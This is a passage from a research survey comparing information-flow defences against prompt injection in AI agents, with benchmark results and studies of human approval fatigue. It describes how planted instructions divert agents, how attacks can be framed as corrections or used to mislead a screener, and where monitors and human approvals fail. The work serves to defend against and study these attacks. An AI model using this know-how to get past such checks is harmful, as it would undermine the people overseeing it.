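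*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) implements an option in between, in which a quarantined model may return free text from a web page only if the user approves the extracted text. The user checks a short extract, such as an address, and the rest of the page stays hidden from the planner.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo, five times each. With o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, the results were:

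| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Plain agent with flow rules | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

Flow rules alone cut the plain agent's approval requests by a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. Hiding untrusted data from the planner removed many more requests, because the planner's context stayed trusted for longer.

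With this model, Prudentia improves on FIDES mostly in TCR@0, which is 9 points higher. The loads of 18.8 and 16.4 are too close to tell apart, given standard deviations across repetitions of 1.9 and 3.5.

Prudentia's lead over the plain agent also shrinks from 34.8 points when the agent may ask no questions (TCR@0) to 11.7 when it may ask one per task (TCR@1). Few AgentDojo tasks need more than one consequential call, and even the plain agent needed only about 0.8 approvals per completed task. The benchmark therefore contains little of the work for which endorsement should help most, such as the ten-item list.

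Across models, the comparison between FIDES and Prudentia varies considerably:

| Model | FIDES: TCR@0 | FIDES: TCR@∞ | FIDES: load | Prudentia: TCR@0 | Prudentia: TCR@∞ | Prudentia: load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

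With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, a difference within the variation between runs. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks alone and had three times the load. The GPT-4o result contradicts Kolluri and colleagues' summary that Prudentia's planning consistently reduces the load compared with all the baselines. Prudentia did reduce the load with the three reasoning models, presumably because they could follow its long instructions better.

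FIDES's load grew as the models improved, from 7.8 with GPT-4o to 41.3 with GPT-5. A more capable model gets through more tasks that require reading untrusted data, after which its actions need approval. With GPT-5, Prudentia avoided this growth and completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 72.3% for the plain agent with unlimited approvals. On the comparison that earlier papers used, flow control did not reduce the number of completed tasks here.

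That result probably makes flow control look somewhat better than it is. Prudentia's instructions tell the model to keep working until it has fully resolved the request, and the instructions for the plain agent and FIDES don't. Some of Prudentia's gain may come from this general advice, which would help an unprotected agent too. The plain agent also completed only 72.2% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 81.9% in Costa and colleagues' earlier experiment.

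With GPT-4o, Prudentia also cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as the plain agent under flow rules, depending on the suite. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce this cost, and they expect that training a model on the instructions would shorten the prompts.

### Why the load fell to zero on WASP

WASP tests web-browsing agents on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Kolluri and colleagues treated clicking, typing and moving between pages as consequential, so the plain agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site, while Prudentia needed none. Attackers diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent with every model on both sites, because planted text often confused the plain agent.

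The load was zero because WASP's only two kinds of task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't depend on what other users have written. Kolluri and colleagues labelled the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted and hid everything users had written. Prudentia could find the right button without opening hidden text, so its context stayed trusted. Without hidden variables, flow rules would have barely reduced the load, since the page text would have made the context untrusted before the first click.

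### Endorsement without a person

An agent can sometimes check an untrusted value without asking the user. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through screenshots and endorses values by comparing them with independent sources. If an email gives a colleague's address, the agent looks the colleague up in the user's contact book and accepts the address only if it matches the one listed there. The component that works out the expected value never sees the untrusted one, and ordinary code makes the comparison. An attacker can therefore make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice through it.

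On 42 tasks adapted from WASP, SA-CUA completed 88.9% with one model and 100% with another, and no attack succeeded. It did much worse on ordinary tasks without attacks, completing about 50% of 99 web tasks, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent, and 31% to 39% of 36 desktop tasks, compared with 58%. Part of the loss occurred because SA-CUA also hid much trusted content, but some tasks depended on claims it couldn't check. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition, when only the seller's description says whether it does. Their agent also sends vague requests such as "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user before it starts, so it still asks some questions. The ten-item email would probably fail as well, unless another trusted source listed the same items.

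### When the content decides the plan

*Trident* (November 2026) focuses on tasks in which untrusted content determines what the agent should do. AgentDojo and WASP have few such tasks. Its agent uses three language models. The planner chooses actions but never sees untrusted text, a quarantined model reads that text, and a third model writes the task's rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the models produce.

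In the caterer example, the planner checks whether the email contains an invoice, which uses one bit of the influence budget. Identifying which of three approved suppliers sent it uses about 1.58 more bits. The agent then takes the supplier's account number from the company's own records and pays the invoice, up to a fixed cap. If a planted line gives new bank details, the monitor blocks the payment without asking the user, because the administrator's rules allow payments only to accounts on record. If the email also requests a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds what the task's rules allow, so the monitor shows that exact payment to the user.

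The budgets formally limit the attacker to at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of actions, with the user's decisions held fixed, where β is the number of bits of answers the planner may receive and σ is the number of bits of feedback about which calls succeeded. This limit can be very loose, since 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences and typical runs used 19 to 26 bits of answers plus 5 to 10 bits of feedback. In the experiments the budgets were too high to stop anything, so the protection came from the hidden text, the rules and the user. Capping both budgets at 32 bits would have reduced task completion under attack by 5 to 15 points.

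*Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. The table gives results for runs with a planted instruction, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with at most one approval | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | – | 68.1% | – |
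| FIDES without approvals, GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | – | 0.1% | – |
| FIDES with approvals, GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 31.1% | 6.5% | 1.19 |
| Trident, GPT-4.1 | 54.2% | 48.1% | 4.1% | 0.91 |
| No defence, Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | – | 12.9% | – |
| FIDES without approvals, Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% | – | 0.0% | – |
| FIDES with approvals, Sonnet 4.5 | 75.2% | 54.7% | 6.0% | 1.46 |
| Trident, Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 57.3% | 3.4% | 1.18 |

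The FIDES rows support Kolluri and colleagues' argument more strongly than their own experiments do. With Sonnet 4.5, allowing FIDES to ask a person raised its task completion from 3.3% to 75.2%. Reporting only the lower figure would hide that FIDES can complete most of these tasks with a person's help.

With approvals, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident on Sonnet 4.5, but it relied more on the user. Its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, and after that the user's review was the only check. In Trident, an approved call must still satisfy the administrator's rules. FIDES's lead came from the 18 tasks where the right actions depend on content the agent reads, and on these it asked for approval about twice per run. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on those tasks, which most need replanning, depending on the model. Of the 48 failed Trident runs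 that were examined, most failed because of mistakes by the models, and only one failed because it needed text that Trident keeps hidden.

### What the counts assume about the person

Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, so no attack can succeed in their AgentDojo experiment. *Trident* instead reports results on ReplanInject for two extreme kinds of user. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, while between 3.4% and 4.8% succeeded across four models when the user approved everything. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of the dangerous requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed, but that error rate is an assumption.

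In these runs, 6% to 9% of Trident's approval requests showed the attacker's call. A person who approved everything would therefore have been right more than nine times out of ten, even though every run contained an attack. The most successful attack tested against Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to an action the user had asked for. The user would have expected that prompt and would have had to notice one wrong detail in it. Asking less often leaves more time to examine each request, but neither paper shows that people would use the time that way.

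Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control can replace human review as a defence against attacks, but not in general. For example, an agent that picks the wrong Alice from a trusted contact list and pays her breaks no flow rule, so the user isn't asked to approve the payment. Trident approves such a call on the user's behalf if all its inputs are trusted.

Flow rules catch mistakes that would send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article by the team behind FIDES, describes an agent answering a user's email. One message contains unpublished sales figures, and another comes from a colleague who isn't entitled to see them. Once the agent has read both, its context label allows only the user to read what it writes, so it can't reply to the colleague without asking.

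The value of a lower approval load depends on why the operator wanted approvals. With o3-mini, the load fell from 48.2 for the plain agent to 16.4 for Prudentia. An operator who wanted approvals only to stop prompt injection can do without most of them, but one who also wants a person to check every payment and deletion for mistakes must keep those prompts, even when the labels would allow the action.

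## Benchmarks: looser label tracking and recovery after a blocked action

When the flow rules would stop a task, an agent has options besides asking a person. It can carry forward only the labels of data that affected its output, which triggers the rules less often but requires an estimate of which data mattered. Or it can keep every label and, after a refusal, look for a permitted way to reach the same result, but someone must have set up the alternatives in advance.

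### Dropping labels that did not matter

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system must assume that a model's output carries the labels of every input. This is often too strict. If an agent reads a company handbook and an untrusted web page to find out when the office closes, its answer counts as untrusted even if only the handbook gives the time.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a way to drop the web page's label:

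1. The model answers as usual, using all the documents.
2. The system picks a looser label, such as "trusted", and selects the documents that this label covers.
3. It measures how predictable the first answer would be to a model that had read only those documents.
4. If the answer is almost as predictable as before, the model answers again from those documents alone, and the new answer gets the looser label.

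In symbols, the system accepts the looser label if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here x is the prompt, y is the first answer, C is the full set of documents and C′ is the selected set. U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and λ is the largest drop in U the operator will accept. When there are many labels, the system tries looser and looser ones until the drop exceeds λ. This search finds every loosest acceptable label only if adding documents never makes the answer less predictable, which isn't always true.

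Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on invented personal records, news articles and agent conversations. On each dataset, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and loosened the label in at least half. In more than 85% of cases from the agent conversations, its label was looser than the one a model gave when asked to predict the label directly. These figures don't measure how many tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES so that it could use such a method but left it out for simplicity, so the FIDES results don't show how much the method would help.

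### How RTBAS decides when to ask

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply the same idea to tool calls. RTBAS divides the agent's history into labelled regions, such as the body of one email, and goes through five steps before each action:

1. A screener picks out the regions that the next action needs.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of those regions.
3. It blanks out every region that the combined label doesn't cover.
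4. The model proposes a call based on what remains.
5. The call runs if the rules allow it under the combined label. Otherwise, the user gets an approval prompt.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One, the judge, is another language model that reads the history and lists the relevant regions. The other lets the agent draft its next message, then uses a small open model to measure attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. A small network uses these measurements to decide whether each region is relevant. They trained this network on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

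RTBAS blanks out regions by label, so if the screener picks one untrusted email as relevant, other text with the same label stays visible too, including any planted instruction. The protection then comes from the check on the tool call.

Screening roughly doubles the tokens and time a run takes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the average run took 2,710 tokens and 4.4 seconds without RTBAS, and 5,852 tokens and 9.7 seconds with the judge. The attention screener added slightly less overhead. Zhong and colleagues estimate that Siddiqui and colleagues' search would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six labels.

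### What the 2% loss leaves out

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. Zhong and colleagues report that it lost only 2% of task completion under attack, compared with an undefended agent. The loss was under 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention screener.

As with FIDES, the loss was larger without attacks, at 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack suite, the agent completed 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with the attention screener, because many tasks require it to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds.

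In this test, the agent skipped every call that would have needed a prompt. It would probably have completed more tasks with a user present, and the test can't show how many prompts RTBAS saves.

Zhong and colleagues measured permission prompts in a smaller privacy test, with 37 tasks in imitations of a payment app, a flight-booking service and an online shop. With the judge, the agent completed 40% of tasks if the user refused every prompt and 83% if the user accepted them all. It asked unnecessarily in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for a system that asks before every call. In another 11%, it hid private data that the correct call needed, when it should have asked to use the data.

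In 70% of cases, the judge identified exactly which kinds of private data a call involved. The attention screener was right in 57%, no better than assuming every call reveals everything in the context. In this test, attention patterns were a poor basis for telling a user what a call would disclose, though they may be good enough to keep a task going.

### What a wrong guess can change

Both methods generate the final output only from data that the chosen label covers. If they instead kept the model's original answer and attached a guessed label to it, one wrong guess could let through a secret or a planted instruction. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security and can only cause an unnecessary prompt or hide information that the agent needs.

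That holds for a call's contents, but not for the agent's decision to make the call. Suppose the user says, "Pay this invoice unless the supplier has withdrawn it", and the withdrawal is in an untrusted email. If the screener marks the email as irrelevant, RTBAS hides it and the agent may pay. The payment contains nothing from the email, so it counts as trusted and runs without a confirmation prompt. Zhong and colleagues would class this as lost performance, even though the user would have paid a withdrawn invoice.

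An attacker may be able to cause such a mistake deliberately, because the judge has to read untrusted text to screen it. A planted sentence could lead the judge to treat the withdrawal as irrelevant. The choice of label can also leak information about a secret, since an outsider who receives a reply may learn that the secret wasn't needed to write it. Guessed labels still limit direct copying, but they don't provide noninterference.

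*GIF* (2026) measures the influence of each piece of input instead of relying on the judge's opinion. It slightly changes the numbers that represent the piece inside the model and measures how far the output probabilities shift. A large shift means the piece had a strong influence, so the system can apply its rules to it. An operator still has to decide how much influence is enough to trigger those rules.

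### How APPA recovers from a refusal

The APPA design keeps every label. Its labels consist of a list of permitted readers and a level of trust. Reading more data can remove readers or lower the trust level, but can't do the opposite. It follows that an agent can't clear a refusal based on its label by reading something else, as *APPA* proves. The refusal instead lists the steps that the operator's policy allows:

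- completing a missing step, such as recording legal clearance before sending a contract
- getting an approval for the call
- passing the data through an approved tool, such as one that removes personal details
- giving the restrictive reading to a child agent

Prudentia tells the planner the rules in advance, whereas APPA works out the options when a call fails.

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it computes what the context label would be afterwards and applies the rules to that label. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in a test scenario that reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after the email was sent. APPA checks again after the call, before the result enters the model's context, because an outside service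 may return something that doesn't match its description.

An approval can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, within limits that the operator sets. Each approval covers one exact call and leaves the context label unchanged, so an agent that gets approval to email a restricted contract must ask again before sending a copy to someone else.

A child agent starts with a copy of its parent's conversation and context label. If the child started with a clean label, the parent could use it to release secrets from that conversation. The child's label tightens as it reads, while the parent's stays the same. Before the child starts, the parent fixes the format of its answer, which may include a yes or no, a number within a range or an item from a list, but no free text. After the child answers, the system discards its conversation but can't undo any actions it took.

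### A support ticket

*APPA* gives the example of a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates internal databases. Anyone can write on the tracker, so if the agent itself opened a tracker page, its context would become untrusted and the rules would block all its later writes to the databases.

The agent instead creates a child and asks it for three values: a ticket number, a severity and the affected component. The child opens the page and returns them. APPA checks their format and passes them to the parent. The parent's label hasn't changed, so it can update the database.

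Later the agent tries to refund a customer. APPA blocks the call and reports that the refund needs a manager's approval. The agent requests approval, receives it for that refund only, and completes the task.

The three values may be false, as in any fixed-format answer, and the operator has to decide whether the parent may treat them as trusted. With a million possible ticket numbers, four severities and ten components, the author of the page could choose among 40 million answers, or about 25 bits. The answer could include another customer's ticket number, and if the agent used it to decide whom to refund, the manager would have to notice the mistake.

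### What APPA completed

*APPA* reports tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench, which already existed, has 24 tasks with attacks such as planting false information in an agent's memory. Bench-Corp has 20 office tasks that APPA's developers designed to test their own mechanisms. Each model ran every task five times with ordinary instructions and five times with instructions that encouraged it to follow commands found in the data.

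Depending on the benchmark, model and instructions, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Adding up the published counts gives these averages:

| Benchmark | Completed without enforcement | Attacks that succeeded without enforcement | Completed with APPA | Attacks that succeeded with APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 90.0% | 32.6% | 70.8% | 0% |
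| Bench-Corp | 91.0% | 32.8% | 89.2% | 0% |

The loss was 19 points on AgentThreatBench but only 2 on Bench-Corp, where the policy and the remedies were designed for the tasks. Part of the AgentThreatBench loss comes from scoring. In three memory tasks, correct fixed-format answers failed because they lacked the exact phrase the scoring program required. These tasks account for at least 84 of APPA's 210 failures on that benchmark.

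The 1,320 runs reused only 44 task designs. If all the runs were independent, zero successful attacks would suggest a true attack success rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. If only the 44 designs are independent, that limit rises to about 7%. Neither limit applies to attackers who study APPA and adapt to it.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full APPA system completed 88.0% of Bench-Corp runs, compared with 56.5% without child agents and 35.0% without remedies. No attack succeeded in either reduced version. Without remedies, the agent still received notice that a call had failed but had no way to carry out a remedy, so the 53-point drop doesn't measure the value of a better error message. Some Bench-Corp tasks, such as a bank transfer that requires outside approval, can't succeed without a remedy. The experiment shows that these tasks need APPA's mechanisms, but not how often ordinary office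 work needs them.

On Bench-Corp, two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. However, APPA's developers wrote the policies for both versions, using Microsoft's software. These policies didn't cover several things that Bench-Corp tests, including exact recipients, the order of steps and limits on repeated sending. In a separate check, the policies also blocked all 30 legitimate deliveries because they didn't link each record to the people allowed to receive it. *APPA* acknowledges that the comparison applies only to these configurations. It shows how poorly a system can perform with a badly fitting policy, but not which system is better.

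*APPA* also reports no approval load. Its high completion rates could therefore require more or fewer approvals than Prudentia's.

### Refusals with instructions for a retry

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks where individual values came from instead of labelling the whole context. It records each tool's inputs and outputs in database tables and treats a proposed call as a new row. A rule can then require that a value in the new row came from a particular earlier record.

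In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. To check out, the agent must read an email containing a verification code, and it also finds an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills. A rule can require the product number in the cart to come from the user's order history. This rule allows the shirt but blocks the pills, because their number came from an email.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu's *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes an earlier version of the rule language, which could only stop a database query or discard the rows that broke a rule. The newer version sends the agent the rule that failed, along with a short message such as "Buy shirt from order history" and the tables it may use. The agent must reply with a database query that shows where each value comes from, and the system checks the new call before running it.

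On AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder tasks than AgentDojo, an agent running Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks with this system, and no attack succeeded. With each of nine other defences, either the agent completed far fewer tasks or many attacks succeeded. Summers and colleagues also changed only how the system responded to a broken rule. Compared with no defence, ending the run reduced completion by 36.2 points and the message "You have violated a security policy" reduced it by 10.5 points, while a specific message raised it by 6.5 points. Attack success was close to zero in all three cases.

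The gain may not carry over to an agent that nobody is attacking, because AgentDyn's runs contain planted instructions and part of the improvement comes from bringing a diverted agent back to its task. The messages may also reveal part of the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote separate rules for each task, and Summers and colleagues checked them against the benchmark's requirements. A message telling the agent to use the order history, for example, explains the refusal but also tells the agent how to do the task.

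Task-specific rules can also be too strict. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, completion rose by an average of 12.7 points across five models, but it fell for Kimi K2.5, which was already close to perfect, because the rules blocked some safe actions. In AgentDyn, the same document can contain both the information a task needs and an attack. The system then relies on a language model to detect planted instructions, so its protection depends on how reliably that model detects them.

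### Labels that last from one request to the next

An agent that does not keep its labels between requests can later treat untrusted data as trusted. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank details on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA stores each result with its label and a description. When the next request arrives, the planner receives the description but not the contents. It writes a complete plan, which can fetch the invoice by reference, and the invoice keeps its original label. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan before anything runs. This prevents a payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocks the payment if the invoice is genuine.

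To test this, SPA's developers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. The flow checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and stopped about 45% of runs. Successful attacks fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Most of this loss came from blocking untrusted data from tools that require trusted data. The need to remember earlier results caused little of it. The agent fetched an available result from an earlier request 95.4% of the time without flow checks and 89.9% of the time with them. With the checks off, letting the planner see the stored contents raised completion by only 3.4 points.

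The loss from flow checks was also about the same when a task was split into several parts (27 points) as when it was a single request (24 points). SPA attaches labels to individual results, so an untrusted invoice doesn't restrict a later request that never uses it. But each test session covered the parts of one task rather than a day of unrelated work, so the result is weak evidence of how labels would build up in a busy assistant.

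### Does an explained refusal cost less?

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares bare and explained refusals more directly. Its system, tested on τ²-bench, checks customer-service agents against company policy. With a bare refusal, the agent learns only that the call didn't run. An explained refusal also includes the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. The rules cover matters such as ownership and confirmation, not information flow.

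The table compares task completion with that of an unprotected agent, in percentage points:

| Response to a blocked call | Summers and colleagues, AgentDyn | Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | −36.2 | not tested |
| General notice | −10.5 | −3.8 |
| Broken rule and a hint | +6.5 | −1.8 |

Agents did better in both experiments when refusals were explained, but by very different amounts. The 2-point difference on τ²-bench could be chance (p = 0.13). The agents' behavior after a refusal is clearer evidence. Across five Qwen models, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, as agents repeated themselves less. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the action more often, in 9.1% of cases instead of 5.5% (p = 0.02).

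The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks when refusals came with explanations and 75.9% when they did not. But of the 43 tasks it solved only without explanations, 35 had no refusals in the run with explanations, so most of the difference must come from ordinary variation between runs.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents recovering from a fault, such as an incomplete access check. Blocking the unsafe step left the task unfinished, but trusted guidance on how to recover helped some models considerably.

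An explained refusal therefore probably disrupts the agent's work less than an unexplained one, if the agent can fix the problem. The agent can easily confirm an exchange with a customer, but no explanation can make an untrusted context trusted again. In that case, the agent needs a remedy such as an approval or a child agent, which someone has to set up beforehand.

A refusal could also include a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. Those 88 are about 5% of all 1,613 policy refusals, because in most of the others the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or not make the call. The agents never received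 the corrections, so the effect on task completion is unknown.

Explanations can reveal information, as errors do, so *Trident* limits the feedback to its planner. SPA gives its planner no feedback, so that the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. This seems stricter than necessary, because SPA checks a plan before any tool runs and uses labels and rules instead of the data itself. An explanation would therefore reveal little about the contents of an email or file. Between 45% and 53% of SPA's runs end in a rejected plan, so even one retry with an explanation could recover many tasks.

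## Controlled studies of people approving agent actions

Researchers who count approval prompts on a benchmark have to assume how well people answer them. In the largest experiment with real people, 86% approved a dangerous command.

### Habituation to warnings

People pay less attention to a prompt they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Researchers studied it in browser and phone warnings long before agents began asking for permission. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study of people repeatedly shown the same security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second showing and kept falling. The drop was much smaller when the warning's appearance changed.

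*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer. In its first experiment, 15 people looked at warnings in a scanner on five consecutive days. Their attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it also fell from day to day.

In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking apps from an online store on their own phones. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and checked that they knew the list. At first, the students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

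The students knew the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke it. But both groups had the same chance to learn that, so the gap between them suggests that attention mattered too. The decline occurred even though the students saw fewer than five warnings on an average weekday.

People may also notice a prompt without understanding it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during a given installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allow. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because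 of the list.

Warnings can work much better than this. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown during everyday browsing. People ignored only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they ignored the warning 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Firefox users had to click three times to continue, and Chrome users once. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. The two browsers had different users, so design may not account for the whole gap.

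Warnings about malicious sites were almost always correct, but identity checks often failed only because a site was set up badly. Approval prompts for agents are more like the identity warnings, because most of the actions that trigger them are harmless. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people with more technical skill ignored warnings more often, which is a concern for coding agents.

### One dangerous command per session

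Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a model reviews each action so that the user doesn't have to. The testers answered approval prompts while doing coding tasks. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

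The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

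The testers would have added little to the reviewer's protection. They refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. However, the testers answered a prompt for every action that needed approval. People might look more closely if they saw only the few actions that a reviewer was unsure about, but this experiment didn't test that.

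Refusals also fell as sessions got longer, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not define "early" or say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who worked quickly and carelessly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, their carelessness would explain part of the drop.

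The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at stake. Older laboratory studies of browser warnings suggest that this affects people's decisions. In one study described by Akhawe and Felt, 36% of the people who used their own bank passwords continued past a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, most of whom played a role with made-up passwords. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Developers working on their own projects might therefore refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did. But people may also take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

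Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones, but weaker evidence about the drawbacks of replacing them with a model. It is not evidence about flow rules, because the automatic reviewer relies on a model's judgement and provides no guarantees.

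### The same request as prompt 60 and as prompt 15

Anthropic's early and late rates roughly indicate how much a lower approval load could help. Suppose a planted instruction leads an agent to ask whether it may upload a file of passwords to an unknown server. If the agent asks before every consequential action, that request might be its 60th prompt of the session. If flow rules let three-quarters of those actions run without asking, the same request would be the 15th.

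Assume that prompt 15 counts as early and that the number of earlier prompts causes the whole drop in refusals. Then:

Chance of approval at prompt 60: 1 − 0.05 = 95%

Chance of approval at prompt 15: 1 − 0.17 = 83%

The user is more than three times as likely to refuse, but still approves the upload about five times out of six. Out of 100 such requests, 12 fewer would succeed. If the rules forbid the upload outright instead of requiring the user's approval, its position in the session doesn't matter.

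The app-store experiment allows a second estimate. Vance and colleagues fitted a model to the students' decisions. For a typical student whose warnings never changed, leaving out the effect of breaks between days, it gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027n

Here p is the chance that a student rejects a risky app after seeing n warnings. It is 84% at n = 15 and 61% at n = 60. These rates are far higher than those of Anthropic's testers, probably because the students had a short list of forbidden permissions and more than a third of their warnings contained one of these. But the odds of refusal fall by a similar factor in both groups, about 3.4 for the students and 3.9 for the testers.

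For warnings that kept changing, the same model gives 89% at n = 15 and 83% at n = 60. In that experiment, varying the appearance of the 60th warning helped about as much as removing three-quarters of the warnings before it. Nobody knows whether this would hold for an agent's prompts, but testing it would take little effort.

### Overreach and users' own rules

People also have to judge actions that no attacker caused. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

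One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the person. The third group set a rule in advance (allow, never allow or ask each time) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | User's own rules |
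|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Time spent per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including setting the rules |

The model could only allow an action or refer it to a person, and it referred all seven overreach actions to people, who made the decisions. The 53.9% therefore doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach.

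People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those helped by the model. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, which weakened the random assignment, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, among those who took part before that.

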